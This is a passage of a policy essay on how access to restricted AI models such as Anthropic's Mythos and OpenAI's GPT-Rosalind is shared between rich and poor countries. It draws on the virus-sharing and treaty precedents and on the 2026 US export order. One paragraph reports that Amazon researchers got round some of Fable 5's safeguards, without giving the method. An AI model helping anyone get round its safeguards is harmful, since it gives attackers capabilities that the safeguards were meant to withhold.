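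Reciprocity is a claim to a return on what a country has contributed. Poor countries supply virus samples and training data, and AI companies pay people there to label data. Someone who has received a fair price has no obvious further claim, just as a bricklayer who was paid to help build a bank isn't owed a loan. But many contributors received nothing. If a government gives away a virus sample so that everyone can benefit, it can fairly complain when a company turns the sample into a vaccine that the country's citizens can't afford. The claim is weaker for text from the internet, since companies took that from rich countries too. Reciprocity also gives no claim to a poor country that has little to contribute. Where a company owes something, it could often pay in cash, which Dennis and colleagues consider more flexible than computing power or access.

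The argument from exposure became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, Tuhu Nugraha argues that countries outside such a group live with a model's consequences without time to prepare or a say in which risks are acceptable. Like the virologist's neighbours, these countries have a stronger claim to protection and a hearing than to the model itself. Many get little hearing. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN review of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which found that the G7 countries had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none.

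A country that relies on a foreign model to run its hospitals or power grid also gives up some of its self-determination. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could threaten to cut off the service unless the country adopts certain policies. But hosted access is safer than open weights because the provider can cut it off. A provider could limit this power by contract, for example by agreeing to suspend a national service only for serious misuse, give its reasons, and allow hospitals time to switch to another system. That would protect the country from arbitrary decisions by the company, but the company's own government could still order it to end the service.

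Shared security is the argument most likely to persuade a government that cares only about its own citizens. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions a computer worm that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and affected more than 200,000 systems worldwide. Rich countries gain when a poor country fixes a network that could spread such a worm. Even rivals can cooperate on this basis. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space. But the argument applies only to dangers that cross borders, so it gives a rich country little reason to help with a disease that stays in one region.

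### Reasons to keep the group small

Each additional recipient of a capability is another place it could leak from. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 11% with 12 recipients, 39% with 50, and 85% with 190. This is a good argument for a small group, but it doesn't justify choosing the group from rich countries, since 50 American companies would add as much risk as 50 equally careful foreign agencies.

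States also differ in their intentions and in how well they supervise laboratories. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and ran its Biopreparat programme anyway, so a government's endorsement offers little assurance when the concern is the government itself. That is a reason to refuse some states, but not to treat a poor country with no weapons programme like a hostile one. A provider could ask every country the same questions, such as whether independent inspectors check its high-security laboratories and whether it would report a leak.

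A third objection is that many countries would gain more from products than from access. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year of ChatGPT Plus, at the January 2025 price of $20 a month, cost at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. Using a restricted biology model also takes laboratory equipment and skilled staff, so a health ministry with a small budget might do better to buy tests. But the objection assumes the products will arrive. During the covid pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines and several producing countries restricted exports.

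### Whether Europe excluded itself

A developer may also stay out of a country, rich or poor, because it fears legal liability. Ieva Ilves, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that Europe's own choices contributed to its exclusion from Project Glasswing. If Anthropic placed Mythos on the European market, the EU's AI Act could require the company to document and test the model and cooperate with regulators. Fines for violations run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Keeping the model in a closed preview may avoid these duties.

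Ilves also blames distrust between Washington and its allies, and Europe's lack of an organisation that can test sensitive models securely. Britain had one in AISI, which received access to Mythos. Ilves wants Europe to build its own testing centre and to create a restricted testing route within the AI Act. (She advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish cybersecurity company.)

The legal part of this argument is the weakest. Ilves cites no statement from Anthropic that the Act influenced its decision. According to Chatham House, the EU said by June 2026 that Anthropic had offered it access after talks, while most of the world was still excluded even though the Act doesn't apply there. The point about testing is stronger because it helps to explain Britain's early access and suggests a step Europe could take. But few countries could afford an equivalent of AISI, so making one a condition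 of access everywhere would be harsh.

Even if Ilves is right about the causes, a hospital in Portugal faces the same attackers whatever its politicians have done, so it still has a claim to warnings and patches. Accepting the legal argument too readily would also give companies an incentive to withhold important defences in order to bargain for weaker safety laws.

### Two treaties that joined restraint to sharing

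Poorer countries have some reason to distrust promises of sharing. In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy peacefully and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Members also agreed to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament.

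Some sharing followed through the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose technical cooperation projects help its members use nuclear technology in fields such as medicine and farming. But Article IV doesn't specify which technologies a country may have. Enriching uranium produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for a bomb. Iran and Western governments have argued for decades about whether the treaty gives Iran a right to enrich.

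Many members without nuclear weapons also resent export restrictions, and objected in 2008 when the main suppliers made an exception for India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Dennis and colleagues cite the treaty as an example of safety restrictions that created a lasting inequality. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 broke down over regional issues. The latest ended in deadlock over Iran in May 2026, as Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still listed peaceful uses of nuclear technology among the subjects that divide the members.

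The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a similar promise. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, and Article X commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" for peaceful biology and requires them to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. But the convention created no counterpart to the nuclear agency, so no international body inspects laboratories or has the job of delivering technology.

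Developing countries have long complained that export controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment break the promise of cooperation in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Exporting countries reply that Article III forbids them to help anyone obtain biological weapons. Both positions are reasonable, and the convention has no practical way to settle the dispute. In 2022, half a century after making the promise, the members agreed to work on a mechanism for cooperation under Article X.

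### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia got a more specific bargain by withholding virus samples that other countries needed. For about 50 years, countries had freely shared flu viruses through a WHO network, which used them to track how flu was changing and to prepare vaccines. In January 2007 Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples.

CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises the officials' explanation. They said foreign scientists had presented analyses of Indonesian viruses without permission, or had invited Indonesians to become co-authors only when a paper was nearly finished. In late 2006, officials learned that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to the network. Under WHO's own guidance, its laboratories should not pass samples outside the network without the supplying country's permission.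 According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without consent. Indonesia feared its people would be unable to afford the products.

The complaint was fair, but Indonesia's response put other people at risk. Scientists needed recent samples to spot dangerous changes in the virus, and Indonesia had recorded 116 human cases by the end of 2007. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous". According to the American Society of International Law, Indonesia agreed to resume sharing in a joint statement with WHO on 16 February 2007. It sent some viruses in September, but the underlying dispute continued. Still, the refusal probably achieved what polite requests would not have. The scientist Peter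 Horby, interviewed in *One world, one health*, said it had a positive effect because it forced people to think about sharing benefits fairly.

The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which WHO's members adopted in 2011. According to *Navigating the policy landscape*, laboratories in the network exchange viruses under one standard agreement, and anyone outside the network who receives a virus signs a binding contract with WHO. In that contract, a vaccine maker might promise to donate part of its production during a pandemic or to sell it at an affordable price. Manufacturers that use the network also contribute money each year.

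WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework has produced:

- more than 100 signed contracts with recipients outside the network
- $350 million in contributions, with support for 86 countries
- commitments covering about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production
- commitments for up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health, but acknowledges that its funds are limited. Even if all the money had gone directly to the 86 countries, they would have received an average of about $4 million each over 15 years. The vaccine commitments are also modest, since low- and middle-income countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people. No flu pandemic has yet tested whether governments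 would let manufacturers export what they promised.

The framework covers only influenza. Its definition of biological materials also leaves out genetic sequences, so a company that can work from a published sequence may never have to sign the contract that comes with a sample. That gap matters more as biological AI tools get better at learning from sequences.

### The unfinished pandemic agreement

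Countries are now trying to extend the same kind of bargain to other pathogens. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left the terms for sharing samples and benefits to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex. In May 2026 they gave the negotiators another year. On 13 November, WHO announced in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) that members still aimed to finish by May 2027.

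The agreement puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". The dispute is over how to make that happen. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals:

| | Africa Group | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and data | Supplying countries keep control of samples and raw data | Existing laboratories and databases work under common rules |
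| Users' obligations | Binding obligations start early | Conditions vary with the type of access |
| Main aim | Control by the supplying countries | Flexibility and wide participation |

Both proposals include binding contracts and a permanent identifier linking each sample to its genetic sequence, so that people could trace both. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefit-sharing from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to applying the full obligations to early research. They feared this would burden small companies and encourage scientists to avoid the system.

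*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a September meeting ended without consensus on which pathogens to cover or on the role of laboratories and databases. The mood was calm, but that month the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

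Without early obligations, companies could take the data and leave the benefits for later, but delays could lead to deaths. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* notes that in 2009 laboratories preparing vaccine strains received the new flu virus within days of its arrival at WHO's centres. It describes concern that negotiating benefits separately with each country, under a treaty on genetic resources that took effect in 2014, could slow such sharing. Standard contracts signed before an outbreak would avoid much of the delay. They could exempt basic research and start payments when a company sells a product.

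### What countries could be offered

Countries left out of AI programmes have less to bargain with than Indonesia, which held viruses that others couldn't easily get. Some of the states that renounced nuclear weapons could have built them, but few countries could build a leading AI model, so promising not to build one gives most countries little leverage. They can still bargain with their data, their customers and the fact that attacks on their networks can spread. Chatham House recommends that middle powers negotiate together, since AI companies need their customers' trust and want to avoid widespread disruption.

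Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to AI systems, and money. For dangerous capabilities, it helps to separate the possible offers further:

| Offer | Claims it answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Products, such as vaccines and patches | Need and shared security | The supplier chooses what to make and may deliver late |
| Funded use of generally available models | Need, and reciprocity if it serves as payment | It doesn't open restricted tasks, and the funding may stop |
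| Hosted access through a regional body | Need that products can't meet | The country still depends on a foreign provider |
| Early warning and evaluation results | Exposure and shared security | They help only if someone can act on them |
| Computing power | Self-determination, and reciprocity if it serves as payment | It is of little use without skilled staff and data |
| Model weights | Self-determination | Nobody can recall them, and running them takes computing power |

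Early warnings should go to the most countries, including some that a provider wouldn't trust with the model. Sending them requires little of the provider and directly addresses the exposure claim. Timing matters because details of an unpatched flaw would also help attackers. The provider could tell the software's maker first, then alert national security agencies as soon as a patch or temporary fix is ready. When it shares evaluation results, it could describe what a model can do without explaining how to do it.

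Countries in need should usually receive products, with hosted access for laboratories whose work requires more. A regional body such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention could vet laboratories, share out a funded allowance and negotiate one contract for many countries. This might help small countries most. Brazil and Namibia both have benefit-sharing laws, but *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* points out that such laws don't guarantee a fair share, and that Brazil's scientific and manufacturing capacity gives it more bargaining power. A regional body could still favour its largest members, so the contract should reserve some access for the others.

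Computing power and weights offer more independence, but they are the hardest to share safely when the capability is dangerous. A cloud provider can withdraw computing power and check what kind of work customers are doing, but that leaves the country dependent on the provider. Countries also have to keep the people who can use the computing power. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Sharing weights makes more sense for models without the dangerous capability. A country could run most of its public services on such models, as India plans to do with some applications, and rely on a foreign provider only for restricted work. Losing the foreign service would then do much less damage.

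The conditions attached to an offer can undo much of its value. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then demand concessions for easing the restriction. A provider can justify conditions that reduce misuse, such as secure accounts and independent audits, but safety doesn't justify requiring a country to buy from one cloud company or support the foreign policy of the provider's government.

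The PIP contracts are a better model for such offers than Article IV or Article X, because they contain specific commitments from companies. Before supplying virus data for an AI tool, a regional body could ask the developer to commit in writing to a fixed amount of hosted use and a share of any resulting vaccines.

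## Measuring how unequal access is between countries

Before a regional body negotiates for access, it needs to know what its members lack. In April 2026, neither a typical bank in Frankfurt nor a public-health laboratory in Kinshasa had access to Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had approved the bank, its staff could have started using the model that week. Besides approval, the laboratory might have needed steadier electricity, a faster internet connection and money to pay for using the model.

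The bank's problem was formal exclusion, meaning that the rules kept it from using the model. The laboratory also lacked practical access, which depends on things like price, power, connectivity, language and computers. Actual use is a third matter, since people who are allowed to use a model and can afford it may still not bother. Each gap has its own data:

| Gap | Main data | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
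| Formal exclusion | Company announcements, lists of supported countries, government orders | Companies keep most partners' names secret, and a country with one approved firm counts the same as a country with fifty |
| Practical access | Internet and electricity statistics, prices, locations of AI data centres | National averages hide well-equipped laboratories, and people can rent computers abroad |
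| Actual use | Companies' usage records, web traffic, surveys | Each company sees mainly its own products, and nobody sees most of what people run on their own machines |

### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in early April. Chatham House counts 12 named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed ones. US government agencies and Britain's AISI also had access.

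Whether the European Union was excluded from restricted cybersecurity models in May depended on the company. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that by mid-May the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting its model. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its own restricted security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and with European businesses and governments.

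Schaefer gives two explanations for Anthropic's position. The White House opposed sharing Mythos more widely, and Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic wanted only proven testers, to limit the risk of a leak. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

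On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the programme's total to about 200. The company didn't name them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 countries that the Financial Times got from a person familiar with the matter: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

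Of those 14 countries, all but India are high-income in the World Bank's classification, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete and may omit partners in those two regions, but the skew toward high-income countries is clear enough.

Counting people makes access look much broader. About 2 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, live in the 14 countries, but more than two-thirds of them live in India. A single approved company there would be enough for India's whole population to be counted.

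Most organisations in the included countries also lacked access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced security capabilities. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme had reached one in a thousand of them. A German hospital without access was in much the same position as a Ghanaian one, even though someone else in Germany had the model.

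However, a count of partners understates how many people the programme helps. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Ghanaian hospital benefits from a patch to its operating system even if nobody in Ghana has used Mythos, but it gets no such benefit for software used only in Ghana.

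### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government used export-control law to restrict both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

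In practice, Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. For the next two weeks, the formal gap in access between Americans and foreigners was as wide as possible, even though neither group had access.

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's security safeguards. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received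 the Amazon report from Anthropic, thought the government's response did not match the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model. It also explains why such an order is hard to obey by cutting off only some users. Under export law, letting a foreign colleague in the next office use a controlled technology can count as an export. A company would therefore have to check both who logs in to the model directly and who uses any internal tool, coding program or automated agent that sends requests to it.

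This would be especially awkward for research, because people on temporary visas earn more than a third of the science and engineering doctorates from American universities. A typical laboratory would have had to split its team by nationality. The H5N1 researchers faced a similar prospect in 2012, when a security review could have required foreign scientists in American laboratories to get a licence.

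### What researchers lost

The order immediately affected Anthropic's foreign-born staff, many of whom need the company's models for their work. Security researchers complained the loudest. Roughly 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model (Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026)). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

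Stamos's claim is too strong, because Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. Fable 5 was also designed to refuse much security work. Among defenders, the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 lost the most, because their model was stronger and had fewer safeguards, and they had no equivalent to switch to.

Biologists lost very little, because Fable 5 was already blocking almost all their questions and the order didn't affect its fallback, Opus 4.8. A virologist in Boston or Berlin could therefore get much the same help on 13 June as on 11 June. Researchers who used Fable 5 for mathematics or programming lost more, although nobody has published a measurement of how much work they lost.

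### How the order ended

The government lifted the order in two steps. A letter of 26 June exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions qualified, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Fable 5 remained under control, as did Mythos 5 for everyone else.

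A second letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

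Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over its other partners at home and abroad. Foreign partners were therefore still waiting after the legal bar was lifted, but a measure of exclusion based on the export rules would have recorded full access from 30 June.

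A test based on the employer had also largely replaced the nationality test. From 26 June, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 if they worked at an approved American power company, but an American engineer at a French power company presumably could not.

A government can also restrict a model by asking its developer to limit access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. No export order or nationality rule was involved, so an index based on published regulations would miss this restriction.

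### Europe gets an older version

In July, the Commission still relied on GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated for access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesperson as saying that European legislation was not up for negotiation. A minister from the United Arab Emirates wanted trusted partners to help set the rules instead of having them imposed.

By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) says ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. Both figures are reasonable, because Europe had been asking for a Mythos model since the spring and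 Mythos 5 came out in June.

A yes-or-no measure would also miss the limits on ENISA's access. That access covers defensive use only, and according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that Britain's AISI hadn't received that version either, although it was among the first outside the United States to test the original. A country can therefore have access and still be a version behind, which matters when each version is noticeably better at finding flaws.

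| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview, and AISI tests it |
| May | The European Commission gets GPT-5.5-Cyber but not Mythos |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | Everyone loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations become eligible for Mythos 5 again |
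| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5, without version 5.1 |
| 30 November | Verified American public-sector defenders can use Mythos 5.2 in a government cloud |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). American agencies now have a version of the service built for them, on Amazon's cloud for US government work. The row doesn't show that Anthropic refuses other governments, whose agencies can apply to its verification programme.

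CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, described the EU as waiting for access in a queue that Washington could close overnight. That is a fair description of the situation in June, but it leaves out the countries that were not in the queue at all. Most reporting on exclusion is about Europe, which has journalists, lawyers and a regulator to argue its case. There is no comparable record of which African or South Asian governments asked for Mythos and how their requests were answered, so there is the least published evidence about the places where access was probably lowest.

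### Biology programmes during an Ebola outbreak

On 17 May, WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency. The Bundibugyo strain, which has no licensed vaccine, caused the outbreak. A specialised biology model might help in this kind of situation.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind existed but was not yet open to qualified organisations everywhere. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported on 29 May that OpenAI was extending it to select agencies of the US government and its allies, and to outside teams building defensive tools. The vaccine coalition CEPI was using it on the outbreak. The other users Buntz names, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, are American. Buntz mentions no Congolese or Ugandan institution, though one may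 have had access without publicity or through a partner such as CEPI.

A week later, and 19 days after WHO's declaration, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. Those without an enterprise account could use a workspace run by OpenAI (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). This removed the main geographic barrier in principle. The user named as an example was Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company with far more money than most ministries of health.

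OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan offers free seats only to laboratories at American universities. A laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda would have to apply as an organisation, under a business agreement. OpenAI doesn't publish the locations of the few organisations approved for the GPT-6 version.

By contrast, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats to researchers around the world, with standard seats free for a year and larger ones at $15 a month. But biologists and chemists on those plans got only the Opus models, and the company was still setting up Mythos access for life scientists in partnership with the US government. A Ugandan virologist could get a good general model for free, but would have had trouble getting the best biology model from either company.

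### Money, power and computers

Practical access is easier to measure, because international agencies have collected statistics on basics such as internet use and electricity for decades. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, and 85% of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa.

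These averages are a poor guide to access at a national virology institute, which probably has a generator and a satellite link. Price may be a bigger obstacle there. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2. If a security team used it to examine 100 million tokens of software and write 10 million tokens of analysis, the bill would be $1,200. That is more than a year's national income per person in any low-income country, since the World Bank's limit for that category in 2025–26 was $1,135. A large bank in such a country could easily pay the bill, but a district hospital might not be able to.

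Language adds to the cost. A 2023 study of language-model tokenisers found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. Newer models have reduced the difference, but speakers of less common languages still tend to pay more and get worse answers. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2025 that countries whose main languages have little digital text had about 20% fewer AI users than expected from their income and connectivity.

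AI computing is the most concentrated resource of all. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries, about one in six, had data centres specialised for AI. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large AI systems, and China had 15%. The United States has 4% of the world's people, so its share of this computing power was roughly 18 times its share of the population. For all other countries except China, the combined share of computing power was about an eighth of their share of the population. The United States therefore had more than 140 times as much computing power per person as this group, which includes rich countries such as Germany and Japan.

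The database covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Location is also an imperfect measure of access, because people can use computers in other countries. A biologist in Nairobi can rent a computer in Ireland, and most users of Claude in Europe send their requests abroad. Having computers within the country matters mainly for working with confidential records, training models, and protecting against a foreign government cutting off the service.

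### Who actually uses AI

Three organisations have used very different methods to estimate AI use by country. Microsoft uses records from its own products, adjusted for how many people have other devices or lack internet access. It estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South".

World Bank researchers estimated that by mid-2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, but only 0.7% in low-income countries did. Anthropic's Economic Index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored about 4.6 and Nigeria about 0.2.

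| Measure, all for 2025 | Richer side | Poorer side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People online | 94% (high-income countries) | 23% (low-income countries) | 4 |
| Working-age people using generative AI (Microsoft) | 24.7% (Global North) | 14.1% (Global South) | 1.8 |
| Internet users who use ChatGPT (World Bank) | 24% (high-income countries) | 0.7% (low-income countries) | 34 |
| Claude use relative to population (Anthropic) | 4.6 (Singapore) | 0.2 (Nigeria) | 23 |

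The ratios range from under 2 to 34 mostly because the comparisons differ. Microsoft's "Global South" combines middle-income countries such as Brazil with some of the poorest in the world, which raises its average. The World Bank comparison isolates the poorest group but leaves out people who use another chatbot. Anthropic's comparison pairs a small, rich city-state with a large, poor country. Claude is also less widely used than ChatGPT, and many of its users write software for a living.

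A regional body should therefore be suspicious of any single number for "the AI divide". For a low-income country, the World Bank's ratio is probably the most relevant, but it counts only people who are already online. If we also count people without internet access, about 23% of the population uses ChatGPT in high-income countries (0.94 × 0.24) and 0.16% in low-income ones (0.23 × 0.007), which raises the ratio to about 140.

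These figures all measure general use, most of which is unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application counts the same as a vaccine researcher. There is no public data on how many virologists or security teams in each country use AI, the number that would matter most for decisions about restricted models.

### Restrictions or poverty

For general use, poverty explains far more of the gap than restrictions do. The 2025 figures predate Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, so that restriction can't have caused them. ChatGPT and Claude were also available in most poor countries. Anthropic found that a country with 1% more income per person tended to have about 0.7% more Claude use per person. By that relationship, a country 50 times as rich per person would use Claude about 15 times as much per person. This is only a correlation, and richer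 countries also have more office workers, better schools and more people who speak English. But no provider could remove those differences by relaxing its rules.

China and Russia are exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in either country, and restrictions clearly account for most of the missing use there. Neither country is poor by world standards, so their exclusion does little to explain the gap between rich and poor countries.

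Restrictions matter much more for the most capable security models. In April 2026, Germany and France had plenty of money, electricity and engineers, but a restriction alone kept nearly all their organisations from using Mythos Preview.

In a poor country, both obstacles apply at once, and their effects multiply. Suppose 100 laboratories could benefit from a restricted model, but only 10 have the staff, equipment and money to use it, and the provider approves one applicant in five. Two laboratories end up with access. The results of removing each obstacle are:

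| Change | Laboratories with access |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The provider approves all who can use it | 10 |
| Every laboratory has the means, but the provider still approves one in five | 20 |
| Both | 100 |

In this invented case, lack of means is the larger obstacle, but neither remedy achieves much without the other. A provider that opens its programme to the whole world may still reach very few poor laboratories. If a donor pays for a laboratory's equipment, the laboratory still won't have access if its application fails. The restriction is quicker to fix, though, because a provider can approve eight more laboratories in a few weeks, while equipping 90 of them might take years.

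### Chinese open-weight models

Formal exclusion largely disappears with open-weight models. During the June order, Chinese models were an obvious alternative for foreign users. In an interview with Scientific American, Woodward feared that the restriction would put people off American companies and let Chinese ones capture the market.

Some evidence suggests this was already happening in places that American companies serve badly. Microsoft estimated that in 2025, people in Africa used the Chinese model DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its share was also high in Russia, Belarus and Cuba. DeepSeek's app is free, so its popularity in Africa may be due as much to price as to restrictions on access.

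The June dispute gives a rough idea of how much an open model can replace. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test, a security team in any country already had that ability. Mythos 5 could do much more, according to Anthropic, and its foreign partners had no open substitute for that. The length of such a lead changes with every release.

Open weights do less to improve practical access. Most people in poor countries will use the largest open-weight models through a hosted service, which is often cheap but still requires an internet connection and a user who knows what to ask. Open weights narrow the gap between countries in permission to use models considerably, the gap in price somewhat, and the gap in skills hardly at all.

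Open-weight models also make the gap harder to measure. A laboratory that runs a Chinese model on its own machine will not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records, and probably not in Microsoft's. This may partly explain why estimates of AI use are low in some countries, although few people in the poorest countries have machines that can run these models.

### No measured effect on health or security

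No published study appears to have shown whether restricted access to an AI model has made any country's health or security worse. Both sides rely on plausible stories about what excluded people could have done.

The closest evidence on security is that the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months, but this doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. Anthropic says the slowest step is now checking, disclosing and patching what the models find. If so, installing patches late may harm an excluded country more than lacking the model does, and late patching was a problem in poor countries long before Mythos existed.

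Organisations got Mythos at different times, in April, June and September, so a better study could compare how quickly similar organisations fixed serious flaws before and after they gained access. Researchers would need the partners' names, which Anthropic mostly keeps private. They would also need to separate software that one organisation wrote for itself from products that everyone uses, because a patch to a common product also helps organisations without access. The 18 days of the export order are less useful because a difference in break-ins would not show up in such a short time.

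The effects on health would take longer to measure. For the Ebola outbreak, researchers would have to find out which laboratories wanted GPT-Rosalind, when each one got it, and whether it led to a working test or vaccine any sooner. Buntz reports that CEPI was using the model but gives no result. OpenAI and Anthropic could make this research much easier, without helping attackers, by publishing how many organisations in each country applied to their programmes, how many were approved and how long the decisions took.

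## Deciding when to tighten, loosen or end a restriction

A restriction usually protects people a little less each month, as rival companies catch up, developers publish open-weight models, and people work out how to rebuild the restricted tools. The break-even calculation compared the lives a restriction saves with the lives lost because of it at one moment. That can justify starting a restriction, but a provider also has to know when to end it.

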